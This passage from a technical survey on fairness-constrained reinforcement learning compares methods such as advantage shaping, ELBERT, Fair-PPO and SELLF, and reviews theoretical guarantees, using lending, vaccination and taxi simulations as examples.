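The change term does distinguish between actions, but it accounts only for the next gap. Suppose one decision would take the gap from 0.20 to 0.21 and then to 0.05, and another would take it to 0.19 and leave it there. The change term penalises the first decision and not the second. With the penalty in the reward and γ = 0.9, the first path is penalised 0.16 and then 0, while the second is penalised 0.14 and then 0.9 × 0.14, a total of 0.27. The penalty in the reward is therefore lower for the path that ends with the smaller gap.

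Before clipping, the change term has the same average effect as a separate penalty with a discount factor of zero. The bank therefore plans ahead for profit but not for fairness. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar criticism: the method aims to shrink the next gap without considering what happens after it.

The term also does not reward improvement. It is zero whether a decision leaves the gap at 0.20 or narrows it to 0.17. A Lyapunov function has to keep falling, but this term only discourages the gap from rising, so the guarantee that the system will settle does not carry over to this method. The gap may still fall in practice, because in many situations at least one available decision would widen it, and training makes that decision less likely.

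### Is this really "without reward engineering"?

The change term also needs the right weight. Suppose β₀ is 1, and the ordinary advantage is +0.01 for the decision that widens the gap and −0.01 for the one that narrows it. With β₁ and β₂ at 0.5, the adjusted advantages are −0.08 and −0.085, so training still favours the decision that widens the gap. To reverse this, β₂ must exceed 0.02/0.03, or about 0.67. If the profit on every loan doubled, β₂ would have to exceed 1.33. Like the fixed penalties earlier, the weight sets how much profit is traded for fairness, and the value needed depends on the scale of the reward.

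Yu and colleagues chose these weights by hand, and the weights differ a lot between tasks:

| Simulation | β₀ (ordinary advantage) | β₁ (threshold term) | β₂ (change term) | Weight of the penalty in the comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to incidents | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 10 |
| Lending | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Vaccination | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

For lending and vaccination, Yu and colleagues first rescale each term to a common range, which makes the weights less sensitive to units. Rescaling doesn't determine how much fairness should count, and it makes the exchange rate harder to interpret, because the rate then depends on which decisions are used to set the range.

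On a poster about the method, Yu and colleagues say that it changes "how-to-optimize" and leaves "what-to-optimize" alone. This is true in the narrow sense that the reward remains the bank's profit. The method also improves on a fixed penalty on the whole gap, because the designer has to state a tolerated gap, below which the bank can pursue profit freely. However, the designer still has to decide how much weight to give fairness above that gap, and the method does not increase this weight if the gap stays too wide. "Without reward engineering" is therefore too strong, because the designer is now engineering the advantage instead of the reward, which makes it harder to see what the trained policy is maximising.

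### Results in three simulations

Yu and colleagues compared their method with plain PPO, PPO with the penalty in its reward, CPO, and simple human-designed rules. They evaluated the policies over 10 trials in the first two simulations and 200 in the third.

In the first simulation, an agent divides six units of attention among several sites where incidents occur at random. A site becomes safer when the agent watches it and more dangerous otherwise. The gap is the largest difference between any two sites in the share of incidents the agent has discovered. The second simulation is the lending problem with credit scores from 1 to 7 and a limit on the equal-opportunity gap. In the third, a disease spreads through the members of a karate club for 20 steps. The agent can give one vaccine per step, and the gap compares vaccinations per new infection in two communities.

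| Simulation | Advantage method compared with a penalty in the reward | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, 5 sites | About equal | Low reward |
| Attention, 10 sites | More reward and a smaller gap | As fair as the advantage method, with more reward early on |
| Lending | Better, but by less than with 10 sites | Among the fairest, but did not make a profit |
| Vaccination | About equal, with the penalty slightly ahead on reward | Among the fairest, but with the lowest reward |

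The advantage method also trained two to three times faster than CPO, although Yu and colleagues report this only for the attention task.

CPO's low reward with five sites reveals a problem with the simulation. Yu and colleagues explain that CPO pushed the incident rates to zero early on. That would be the best possible outcome for a real city, but the simulation rewards the agent for discovering incidents, so an agent that prevents them all gets no further reward. The PPO agents got more reward by keeping the incident rates at a level they could manage. The vaccination measure has a similar weakness. It counts every dose, including doses for people who are already immune or infected, which have no effect in the simulation, so an agent could close the gap by wasting vaccine.

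In lending, the advantage method was less fair than a rule that maximised profit under equal opportunity, but it earned more, even though the rule used the true repayment probabilities. Both fair versions of PPO also earned more than plain PPO. A constraint cannot raise the highest profit a bank could make, so plain PPO must have failed to find the most profitable policy. Yu and colleagues note that the agents that made more loans generally earned more, so the fairness terms may have raised profit simply by leading the bank to lend more. Some of the differences between the methods could therefore reflect how well each one explored rather than how well it balanced profit and fairness.

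The comparison also lacks the most obvious competitor, PPO with an adjustable multiplier. It would not need a hand-picked weight and would probably train about as fast as the advantage method. CPO's failures are also hard to interpret, because the tables of settings cover only the versions of PPO and do not show how carefully CPO was tuned.

### What later tests found

Xu and colleagues repeated the experiments and concluded that two of the original tasks were too easy. With five sites, plain PPO had a gap of only about 0.05 without a fairness requirement. In the vaccination task, every method with a fairness requirement reached almost the same low gap. We can therefore learn little from the ties in Yu and colleagues' results about which method is better.

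Xu and colleagues made both tasks harder. In their vaccination task, people who had recovered could become susceptible again. The advantage method left a relatively large gap, while the penalty in the reward reduced the gap to 0.01 but earned much less reward. In lending, both methods left gaps of more than 0.08, compared with 0.16 for plain PPO and 0.02 for Xu and colleagues' own method, which takes all future steps into account. Xu and colleagues used different weights for the advantage method than Yu and colleagues did, for example 0.25 instead of 0.5 for both fairness terms in lending. Better tuning might have improved its results, but needing to retune the weights is also a drawback of using a penalty.

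A policy can also meet its fairness target while other differences between the groups grow. In *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024) ran the advantage method in a lending simulation, where it kept the equal-opportunity gap below 0.1. But the difference between the two groups' credit scores grew during the simulation and ended up larger than under any other method they tested. The advantage method did not account for this difference because its fairness terms measured only the approval gap.

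Hu and colleagues changed the advantage so that it increases when the difference between the groups' credit scores shrinks, provided that the approval gap is small. During training, their method also switches the decision on an applicant if the policy is almost undecided and the other choice would make the approval gap smaller. In the lending simulation, these changes kept the approval gap below 0.1 and steadily reduced the difference in credit scores, with about the same reward as the other methods. However, they add more settings to tune, including how undecided the policy must be before its decision is switched.

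### A penalty in the training loss

A third place for a fairness term is the *loss*, the formula that PPO uses to adjust its networks. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, do this for groups of agents that share an environment. Their method, Fair-PPO, compares agents that have some disadvantage with agents that do not. For demographic parity, which here means equal rewards for both kinds of agent, the penalty is

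$$\alpha \sum_{x,y} \left| \mathrm{Rew}_x - \mathrm{Rew}_y \right| + \beta \sum_{x,y} \left| V_x(s) - V_y(s) \right|$$

where *x* is an agent with the disadvantage and *y* is one without it. The first part looks back at the total rewards that the agents have collected. The second part looks forward, comparing the rewards that their value functions predict. Unlike Yu and colleagues' change term, these predictions cover the whole future.

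The formula doesn't specify how the penalty changes behaviour. Rewards agents have already collected are fixed numbers, so adding them to the loss changes the policy only if the program also estimates how those rewards depend on the policy. Training could also shrink the forward-looking part of the penalty by making the predictions more alike without changing what anyone receives.

In an earlier version of the paper, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Fair-PPO in a game where agents plant, ripen and eat berries. Some agents prefer red berries and others prefer blue, and half of each group can move only every second turn, to represent an impairment. They trained policies with α and β set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and tested each on 1,000 new games. The best combinations reduced the difference in rewards between faster and slower agents by 50–60%.

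Under the fairest policy, the faster agents collected 56% less reward than with plain PPO, and the slower agents collected 53% less. These losses could account for most of the improvement in fairness, because the measure is a difference in rewards and shrinks when everyone receives less. For example, if the faster agents had originally collected 100 units and the slower ones 50, they would now collect 44 and 23.5. The difference would fall by 59%, from 50 to 20.5, but the slower agents' reward would rise only from 50% to 53% of the faster agents' reward.

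La Malfa and colleagues found no simple rule for choosing the weights. The fairest policy for demographic parity had α = 0 and β = 0.25, and raising both weights to 1 made the result less fair. They also tried a counterfactual measure, which compares games where every agent has the impairment with games where none does. On that measure, Fair-PPO beat plain PPO only when the weights were high. A designer would therefore have to search for new weights for each fairness measure.

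The 2026 version by La Malfa and colleagues adds a hospital simulation, in which agents coordinate operations for patients with different needs. It reports that Fair-PPO performs about as well as other fair reinforcement-learning methods, and that the lower efficiency did not make rewards more unequal across the whole population, as measured by the Gini index. The index depends only on relative shares, so it would stay the same if everyone lost half of their reward.

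## What if the fairness measure is a ratio, not a sum?

The constrained methods in the earlier sections assume that the quantity they limit is a sum over time, as profit is. An approval rate is one total divided by another, and the bank's decisions can change both. Under equal opportunity, for instance, the denominator is the number of applicants who would repay, which depends partly on past loans. A designer can turn some limits on rates into limits on sums, but not the most common one, a limit on the gap between two groups' rates.

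### Which limits add up

A limit on the gap between two groups' returns is easy to handle because the difference between two sums is also a sum. The limit can be written as two limits, one in each direction. For more than two groups, *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the limit on the largest difference with a separate inequality for each difference.

A minimum rate also fits. Let $S$ be the long-run number of approved repayers in a group and $D$ the long-run number of all its repayers. Then

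$$\frac{S}{D} \ge 0.75 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad S - 0.75\,D \ge 0$$

The right-hand side is a sum in which each approved repayer adds 0.25 and each rejected repayer subtracts 0.75. In the 40-applicant example, group B has four of each, so its total is −2 and the group misses the minimum. With six approved and two rejected, the total would be zero.

Multiplying out does not help with a gap between two rates. The limit $S_A/D_A - S_B/D_B \le \delta$ becomes

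$$S_A D_B - S_B D_A \le \delta\, D_A D_B$$

which contains products of long-run totals, and no reward for single steps adds up to such a product. If the policy cannot change $D_A$ and $D_B$, they are constants and the limit is linear again. That is why the earlier demographic-parity constraint worked: the share of applicants from each group was fixed.

The products also break the convexity behind the zero-duality-gap theorem. Suppose two policies lead to different numbers of applicants who would repay:

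| | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Second policy | 1 of 10 | 10 of 100 | 0 |
| One run of each | 91 of 110 (83%) | 19 of 110 (17%) | 65 points |

Both policies have no gap, but a mixture of them has a very large one.

Xu and colleagues conclude that constrained methods do not apply directly to such gaps. This is true of a single constrained problem, but a series of such problems can handle a gap. If the gap is at most 5 points, both rates lie between some level and that level plus 5 points. For any chosen level, these minimum and maximum rates are linear constraints. A designer could train at a range of levels and keep the most profitable policy, though this would take many training runs.

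Some non-linear measures are easier to handle. The Jain index of *n* amounts is the square of their sum divided by *n* times the sum of their squares. It equals 1 when all amounts are equal, and 0.8 for amounts of 12 and 4. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) shows that a minimum on this index becomes a convex constraint after multiplying out the denominator, so any weighted average of two acceptable sets of amounts is also acceptable.

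### Dividing before or after adding

A designer who measures rates over time also has to choose between averaging the rates from each period and dividing the totals. Suppose a bank approves 1 of 2 applicants from one group in a quiet month and 90 of 100 in a busy month. The mean of the two monthly rates is 70%, but the rate from the totals is 91/102, or 89%. If the bank approves 70% of another group each month, the gap between the groups is zero by the first calculation and 19 points by the second.

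The mean of monthly rates gives each applicant in the quiet month 50 times the weight of one in the busy month. Approving the other quiet-month applicant would raise the mean from 70% to 95%, but the pooled rate by only one point. Xu and colleagues call this unequal weighting *temporal discrimination*. In their example, a bank rejects all applicants in the first period, 100 red and one blue, and approves all applicants in the second, one red and 100 blue. The two groups' approval rates are equal in each period, but overall the bank has approved 1 of 101 red applicants and 100 of 101 blue ones.

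Whether the bank discriminated is debatable, since it treated everyone who applied at the same time alike. If it ran out of money in the first period, the period-by-period measure seems fairer. If it could predict when each group would apply, the pooled measure detects a policy that the period-by-period measure misses. But a pooled limit, like any limit on an average over time, lets a good year offset a bad one. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) avoids this by imposing its limit at every step.

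Fairness over a very long period is also hard to learn. In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025), a program trained with PPO became much worse at keeping benefits equal among several agents when the period was 5,000 steps or longer. This is partly because a single decision barely changes an average over thousands of steps, so the program gets almost no signal about fairness. The paper addresses this by giving recent benefits more weight than old ones, which sacrifices the equal weighting that Xu and colleagues wanted.

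### Training on the ratio itself

Xu and colleagues call their pooled measure the *Equal Long-term Benefit Rate*, or ELBERT. At every step, each group has a *supply*, such as approved repayers, and a *demand*, such as all repayers. A group's benefit rate is its total supply $S_g$ divided by its total demand $D_g$, and the policy's bias $b$ is the largest difference between any two groups' rates. Training maximises

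$$V_0(\pi) - \alpha\, b(\pi)^2$$

To do this, PPO needs the gradient of a ratio, which the quotient rule provides:

$$\nabla \frac{S_g}{D_g} = \frac{1}{D_g}\left(\nabla S_g - \frac{S_g}{D_g}\,\nabla D_g\right)$$

Supply and demand are both sums, so each has an ordinary policy gradient. The program learns a value function for each of them and gives PPO the combined advantage

$$A^{\text{fair}} = A - \alpha \sum_g \frac{\partial (b^2)}{\partial z_g}\,\frac{1}{D_g}\left(A^S_g - \frac{S_g}{D_g}\,A^D_g\right)$$

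where $z_g$ is group *g*'s rate, and $A^S_g$ and $A^D_g$ are the advantages for its supply and demand. The expression in the last brackets has the same form as the minimum rate above, with the group's current rate in place of 0.75. For one small update, the ratio can therefore be treated as a sum.

In the 40-applicant example, the rates are 75% and 50%, so the derivative of $b^2$ for group B is −0.5. Suppose that, compared with the policy's average action, approving a certain applicant from group B adds 1 more to the group's long-run supply and 0.4 more to its demand. The fairness term then raises the advantage of approval by α × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4)/8, or 0.05α.

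Xu and colleagues inconsistently discount the totals in training but not when measuring the final gaps in their experiments. At γ = 0.99, an applicant who arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as one today, so training still weights people by when they apply.

The method had a small gap in lending and a gap of 0.01 in the harder vaccination task, where it earned as much reward as plain PPO. In a harder attention task, with 30 units of attention to divide among five sites, it had the smallest gap and the highest reward.

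With five sites, the gradient of the largest gap jumps whenever a different site becomes the best or worst served. Xu and colleagues therefore train on a smooth approximation, which can exceed the true gap by up to 2 log(*M*)/β for *M* groups. At their setting of β = 20, this bound is 16 points. The approximation error seems to have done no harm, because β = 100 led to the same final gap.

The fixed weight α is a more serious weakness. Xu and colleagues define the problem with a maximum gap, but their training objective replaces this limit with a penalty weighted by α. They chose values of α from 10 to 200,000 for different tasks and found that the gap could grow again if α was too large. A designer could keep the limit by using the same gradient with an adjustable multiplier, though without the zero-duality-gap guarantee.

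### Changing the denominator

A bank can also raise a group's rate by reducing that group's demand. Group B's rate is 4 out of 8, or 50%. If three of the rejected repayers become unable to repay, the rate rises to 4 out of 5, or 80%, with no extra loans. The minus sign in front of $A^D_g$ gives the policy credit for reducing demand.

Xu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and checked for it. In lending, the disadvantaged group's supply rose a lot, but its demand also fell slightly, and both changes narrowed the gap. In the attention task, where demand is the number of incidents, the gap closed largely because incidents increased at the best-served site and decreased at the worst-served one. Xu and colleagues suggest adding demand to the objective with its own weight. Demand is a sum, so a designer could also set a minimum for it as an ordinary constraint.

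### When nobody sees the outcome

To calculate demand, a lender has to know how many of the people it rejected would have repaid. When Valdrighi and colleagues hid those outcomes, ELBERT was one of the three methods that missed their fairness target by a wide margin.

A model can predict the missing outcomes, but its errors can hide unfairness. The bank rejected 15 people from group B, and four of them would have repaid. If the model predicts that only two would have, the bank counts six repayers instead of eight, and group B's approval rate among repayers appears to be 4/6, or 67%. If the predicted total for group A is correct, its rate is still 75%. The gap then appears to be 8 percentage points instead of 25, and training may produce a policy that exploits such errors instead of treating anyone more fairly.

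Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the true gap stays within its limit if the apparent gap and the error from the predictions are each at most half the limit. For equal opportunity, both must be even smaller. The bank cannot observe the error among rejected people, so the researchers' method, SELLF, estimates it from approved people, giving more weight to those who resemble the rejected. SELLF also penalises the policy when the people it rejects look very different from everyone approved so far, which pushes the bank to approve some riskier applicants.

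This works only if everyone the bank might reject had some chance of approval under an earlier policy. Otherwise, the bank has no evidence about that kind of applicant. The theory also assumes that how people respond to decisions does not change over time.

In the lending simulation, each bank started with 1,000 units. Plain PPO finished with 1,625 and SELLF with 1,246. Valdrighi and colleagues also tested a version that rejected everyone whose chance of approval was below 25%, which breaks the assumption about earlier approvals. That version still met the target gap of 0.05 and finished with 1,326.

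The other two simulations were harder. In one, the program decided whether to grant bail, and the gap was the difference between groups in how often its decisions were right. SELLF's gap was 0.05 and plain PPO's was 0.09. A constrained method had a gap of 0.13 and finished every run with the same 1,000 units it started with, presumably because it refused bail to everyone. The other simulation covered admissions to an exam-preparation programme, and the gap was the difference between groups in how many people would pass. No method reached the target of 0.05 in this simulation. SELLF's gap was 0.12, the same as that of a method that saw the hidden outcomes, and plain PPO's was 0.15.

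Employers and fraud investigators have the same problem. Cimpean and colleagues point out that a company can judge the performance of only the people it hires, and that a bank learns whether a card payment was fraudulent only if it checks the payment or the customer reports fraud. Random checks can supply the missing data cheaply for card payments, but in lending each random check requires making a loan that may not be repaid.

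### Groups that overlap

A bank can approve men and women at the same rate, and northerners and southerners at the same rate, while excluding some combinations of sex and region. If the four combinations are equally common and the bank approves all northern men and southern women but nobody else, the approval rate is 50% for each sex and each region. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics can define 2²⁰ overlapping groups, more than a million, which is too many to give each its own multiplier.

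*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing all the groups. It requires every group to receive at least a minimum total reward and treats training as a game between a learner and a regulator. In the simplest version, the regulator searches for the group furthest below its minimum and puts all the weight on it, or puts no weight on any group if they all meet the minimum. The learner then trains a policy for the average of the weights so far. These two steps repeat, and the final policy is a random mixture of the policies from all rounds.

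For problems with few states, Eaton and colleagues prove that the number of rounds a more elaborate version needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, which is about 4.6 for a hundred groups and 14 for a million. The bound also grows with the sixth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies it by 64. A different version handles large problems if a small set of test cases can tell any two groups apart, as is true when groups are defined by combinations of yes-or-no characteristics. Both results assume that the regulator's search and the learner's ordinary training problem can be solved efficiently. The simplest version, which they used in their experiment, has no useful limit on its running time.

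In a small experiment, an agent moved around a network whose locations belonged to three groups, and each group had to receive an average reward of at least 0.04 per step. All three groups reached this minimum after a few rounds, whereas without the requirement the agent went to a location worth 0.3 and stayed there. Each location belonged to exactly one group, so the experiment did not test the method on overlapping groups or at the scale of a million groups.

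The method works with sums, but it is strange to require the same minimum total for a group of 5 and a group of 500. Eaton and colleagues allow a different minimum for each group. A minimum approval rate would also work, because multiplying by the denominator turns it into a condition on a sum. But in a group with only five repayers, a single decision changes the rate by 20 percentage points, so the regulator could often be reacting to chance.

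### Scoring everyone's outcome instead of limiting the gap

Eaton and colleagues point out that raising the lowest group's reward as far as possible leaves every group at least as well off as any policy that makes all groups equal. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, optimise a more general class of fairness functions, which includes this one. Their objective, for a platform with *N* participants such as taxi drivers, is

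$$V_0(\pi) + \lambda\,\rho\big[V_1(\pi), \dots, V_N(\pi)\big]$$

where $V_0$ is the platform's return and the other values are the participants' returns. The function ρ must never fall when someone gains, must ignore who is who, and must equal the common value when everyone gets the same. It must also be *concave*, so that averaging two sets of outcomes never scores less than the average of their scores.

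One such function is the weighted formula of Siddique and colleagues, which gives the most weight to the lowest outcome. If the lowest outcome gets all the weight, the formula becomes the max-min rule of the philosopher John Rawls.

These functions are not linear, but they are concave, which suits optimisation. Returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so a concave function of the returns is also concave in the occupancy measure. *FairDICE* (2025) uses this to turn fair training into a convex problem, which has a single solution when the function is strictly concave.

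A concave score also avoids a weakness of gap measures, which can improve when everyone receives less. In the earlier berry-game example, the gap shrank mainly for this reason. With weights of 0.7 on the lower reward and 0.3 on the higher, the concave score falls from 65 to about 30, so training on it does not reward this change.

However, the designer still has to choose λ and the shape of ρ, and a high score does not guarantee that the gap stays below any particular limit. The approach therefore suits a platform that wants to balance its drivers' incomes more than it suits a lender that must meet a stated limit.

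Tu and colleagues also prove that if all participants are identical, the platform can simply maximise its own return plus λ times the participants' average, provided that its policy ignores which participant is which. Suppose a policy earns one driver 10 and another 4. If the platform randomly decides which driver gets which role, each can expect 7, the total is unchanged, and the score with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 rises from 5.8 to 7. The result is fair only in expectation, since one driver still ends up with 4.

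They tested the idea in a taxi simulation based on New York trip records, with 15 zones and between 60 and 300 taxis. Their method scored 19–26% higher than one that also learned prices but assigned taxis for immediate gain. A rule that gave rides to the lowest earners first did much worse, but it used a fixed, much higher price, so the comparison is weak evidence about the rule itself.

A test with four zones isolated the effect of ignoring which taxi is which. The platform's policy decided how many taxis should take each action, and then either a random draw or a fixed order determined which ones. Average income was similar under both methods, but the fairness score was clearly lower with the fixed order. With 60 taxis and random assignment, drivers earned 45.9 on average, and the fairness score was still 44.2 with half its weight on the lowest earner.

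The theorem does not apply to the bank, because its two groups of applicants have different chances of repaying. Swapping an applicant from group A with one from group B changes the bank's profit as well as who gets the loan. Tu and colleagues leave such mixed populations to future work, along with how to balance fairness within each type of participant against fairness between types.

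## What can be guaranteed?

A bank that trains its lending policy on real applicants can treat some of them unfairly during training, even if the finished policy respects the fairness limit. Theorems about fair training therefore differ in whether they cover the average over training, the finished policy, every decision made during training, or people outside the training data. One of the earliest results, which used a very strict fairness requirement, was negative.

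### Never favouring the worse action

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, required fairness in every decision, starting with the first. Their definition does not compare groups. It compares the actions available in one situation, such as recruiting from one pool of applicants or from another, by their long-run value $Q^*(s,a)$ under the best possible policy. Whenever

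$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a')$$

the program must choose *a* with at least the probability of *a′*. Two equally good actions must therefore have equal probabilities. Until the program has strong evidence that one action is better, it has to choose at random.

This can make learning extremely slow. In the proof, a program moves along a row of *n* states. Going right leads to the next state, and going left leads back to the first. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except the last, which may give 1. Until the program reaches the last state, it has no evidence of whether going right is better than going left or exactly as good, so it has to choose between them with equal probability at every step. To reach the end it needs *n* − 1 moves to the right in a row, which takes $2^n - 2$ steps on average. That is 1,022 steps for 10 states and more than a million for 20. A program without the fairness requirement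 can reach the end of the 20-state row in 19 steps.

With *k* actions, the number of steps needed for near-optimal reward grows like $k^n$, which is exponential in the number of states. Jabbari and colleagues tried two ways of relaxing the rule. The first, which allows the probability of a worse action to exceed that of a better one by a small amount α, barely helps. With α = 0.1, the program can go right 55% of the time, but the 20-state row still takes about 190,000 steps.

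The second relaxation only forbids the program from favouring an action whose long-run value is more than α below that of another action. Far from the end of the row, discounting makes the prize so small that neither move can be worse than the other by more than α, so the program may walk right. It needs the coin only on a final stretch, whose length depends on the discount factor γ and not on the number of states.

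Their algorithm for this version, Fair-E³, acts at random in unfamiliar states until it can estimate the value of every action there. It then discards the actions that are clearly worse than the best one and plans with the rest. The bound on the number of steps it needs is polynomial in the number of states, and doubling the states multiplies the bound by 32. The bound is still exponential in 1/(1 − γ), and Jabbari and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this. For 10 states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and tolerances of 0.1, the bound is more than 10²⁷ steps, ignoring constant factors. The researchers did not try to make the bound tight, but the result shows what is possible in principle and does not give a bank a usable method.

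The definition also protects applicants only weakly. It measures an action's quality by the firm's own long-run reward, so a bank may always favour the more profitable group. Jabbari and colleagues point out that a program could even favour group A whenever A is the better choice and pick at random whenever B is better. Their lower bound does not apply to limits on a gap between groups, because such limits let the bank prefer one action over another before it has proof that the first is better.

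### Four training runs under the same limit

Limits on a gap allow much better results, but the guarantees vary. Suppose the limit is 10 points and the bank trains for four rounds.

| Gap in each round (points) | Average gap | Final policy | Rounds over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 4, 16, 4 | 10 | Within the limit | 2 |
| 4, 4, 4, 16 | 7 | Over the limit | 1 |
| 30, 14, 9, 9 | 15.5 | Within the limit | 2 |
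| 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | Within the limit | 0 |

The second run has the lowest average gap but ends with an unfair policy. The third ends with a fair policy after treating its first applicants very unequally. Only the fourth protects the applicants in every round.

### Fairness on average over training

Many theorems bound the total violation of the limits and the *regret*, which is the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy within those limits. If either total grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, its average per round shrinks towards zero. For example, if the total violation over *K* rounds is at most 20√*K* points, the average violation is at most 2 points after 100 rounds and 0.2 points after 10,000. The total can still rise between those rounds, from 200 points to 2,000.

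*Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound of this kind for a lender that does not know how its applicants will respond. The state is the whole population, including everyone's features, group and repayment behaviour, and the action is a lending rule. The algorithm estimates the long-run reward and fairness of each rule, adds a bonus for rules it has rarely tried, and adjusts a multiplier after each episode. With high probability, both the regret and the total violation grow like √*K* over *K* episodes.

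The main assumption is that a list of *d* numbers can describe every combination of population and lending rule, so that rewards, unfairness and the probability of each next state are all linear in those numbers. Some policy must also keep unfairness below the limit by some margin. Real populations may not have this linear structure. In their experiments, Yin and colleagues trained a neural network to find features that approximately satisfy it. They also tested a deep reinforcement-learning method with changing weights on reward and fairness, which has no guarantee.

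Even when the assumptions hold, the bound becomes useful only after many episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it is $H^2\sqrt{d^3K}$, where *H* is the number of steps in an episode. With 10 steps and 10 features, it falls below the largest possible violation only after about 100,000 episodes. No bank will complete that many if each episode is several months of lending.

Because the limit is on an average, good episodes can cancel out bad ones. One of the measures of unfairness is the square of the approval gap. If the limit corresponds to a steady gap of 10 points, the bank could alternate between episodes with a 14-point gap and episodes with no gap, and its total violation would be zero.

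The same is true of a newer result for systems that run continuously, without separate episodes. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) bounds both the regret and the total violation after *T* steps by an amount that grows like √*T*, ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can achieve a slower rate for both at once. Earlier methods with the same rate needed either stronger assumptions or calculations that nobody knows how to do efficiently. The best efficient ones had bounds that grew like $T^{2/3}$, which is ten times as large as √*T* after a million steps.

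Like the state augmentation in the section on multipliers, their method gives the policy information about past violations, in this case the running total itself. A fixed formula turns that total into a penalty on the next violation. Suppose *T* is 10,000 and some policy meets the constraint with 0.1 to spare. When the running total is 10, the penalty is about 2 units of reward per additional unit of violation. It is about 10 at a total of 50, and always 20 above 100. Because the formula never changes during training, the program doesn't have to learn values for a reward that shifts whenever a multiplier does.

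The theorem covers constraints in general, but only when each action's contribution to the constrained total is known in advance. A bank knows this contribution for demographic parity but not for equal opportunity. The theorem also requires a finite number of states, few enough to fit in a table. With 10 states, two actions and 10,000 steps, the calculation already takes on the order of two trillion operations.

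### A final policy within its limit

A bank that trains entirely in simulation cares more about the final policy than about violations during training. Many theorems guarantee only that this policy violates the limit by at most a small error ε. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) removes that error by training against a slightly stricter limit, which leaves a safety margin like the one Achiam and colleagues used.

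The margin reduces the reward. In the earlier example where a bank earns 4*p* − 5*p*² from approving a share *p* of group B, training for a gap of 8 points instead of 10 lowers its profit from 0.75 to 0.728. More data allows a smaller margin. The data needed by Bai and colleagues' method grows like 1/ε², where ε is now the reward lost compared with the best policy. For the previous method with no violation, it grew like 1/ε⁵. Cutting the loss to a tenth takes 100 times as much data with the new method and 100,000 times as much with the old one.

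The algorithm assumes a simulator that can produce the next state for any state and action, any number of times. The algorithm also keeps a table of occupancy measures, averages it over all rounds of training and converts the average into one policy, so the bank does not have to rely on the last policy of the run. The proof does not apply to neural networks, because they have no such table to average.

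### Few violations while learning

*Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* guarantees more about the learning period, because it requires equal approval rates across groups, or equal rates among those who would repay, at every step. It measures the violation as the absolute gap between the groups' rates, averaged over the steps of an episode.

After each batch of episodes, the program estimates from its records how applicants' scores change. It then looks for the most rewarding policy that meets the fairness requirement according to those estimates. Early estimates are poor and might rule out the best policy, so the program starts with a loose requirement and tightens it as data arrives. This means early policies can be quite unfair. After a certain number of episodes, the fairness violation and the lost reward in episode *k* are both at most proportional to $k^{-1/3}$,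 ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving these bounds therefore takes about eight times as many episodes.

The proof assumes that every state can be reached from every other in a single step, with a probability above some fixed minimum, whatever the bank decides. The lending simulation with scores from 1 to 10 violates this assumption because a score moves by at most one point at a time. The proof also assumes that the best fair policy gives every applicant some chance of approval and some chance of rejection, and that the training data include whether each applicant would have repaid, even those the bank rejected.

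In an experiment with five credit-score levels based on US data, the method had smaller violations at a given reward than a version with a fairness penalty. Its results also varied much less between runs. But even with so few states, each update requires solving a non-convex problem of a type that is generally NP-hard. The experiment used a commercial solver with a limit of 300 seconds per problem, and updated the policy only when the number of episodes had doubled.

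### No violations while learning

*Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Satija, Lazaric and colleagues, 2023) proves that a program can learn without ever breaking its fairness limit, with a probability as high as the designer chooses. The limit applies to the difference between two groups' expected returns, such as the number of loans a member of each group can expect. The program must start with a policy that already meets the limit by a known margin. Without such a policy or any knowledge of the environment, no algorithm could guarantee that its first decisions are fair.

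The method works in the opposite direction from the stepwise one, starting with a strict requirement and loosening it. For each candidate policy, it takes a high estimate for one group and a low estimate for the other, and allows the policy only if this pessimistic gap is within the limit. Suppose each episode is a single loan decision and the limit is 10 points. A policy appears to approve 62% of group A and 55% of group B, with an uncertainty of 3 points either way. The estimated gap is 7 points, but the true gap could be as large as 65 − 52 = 13, so the bank cannot use the policy yet. With nine times as much data, the uncertainty falls to about 1 point. The gap is then at most 63 − 54 = 9 points, so the bank can use the policy.

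The program runs the starting policy until it has collected enough data, then picks the most promising policy from the cautious set. Its regret grows like √*K*, so it still approaches the best fair policy.

Satija and colleagues suggest approving everyone as the starting policy for a lender. That gives both groups the same number of loans, but it can be expensive. In the earlier example of 40 applicants, of whom 24 would repay, approving everyone loses 8 units, while the bank's original decisions earn 0.8. The theorem would also apply to a bank that starts by refusing everyone and then adds loans cautiously.

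In the lending simulation, the method almost never broke the limit. A simpler method that trusted its current estimates lost very little reward but broke the limit many times.

A fairness guarantee for one measure of benefit does not carry over to another. In *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, two groups of simulated swimmers try to swim up a river with seven positions. One task rewards them for reaching the far end, and the other for passing the third position. A policy trained on the first task alone with Satija and colleagues' program had a large gap between the groups on the second task, although both tasks required swimming in the same direction.

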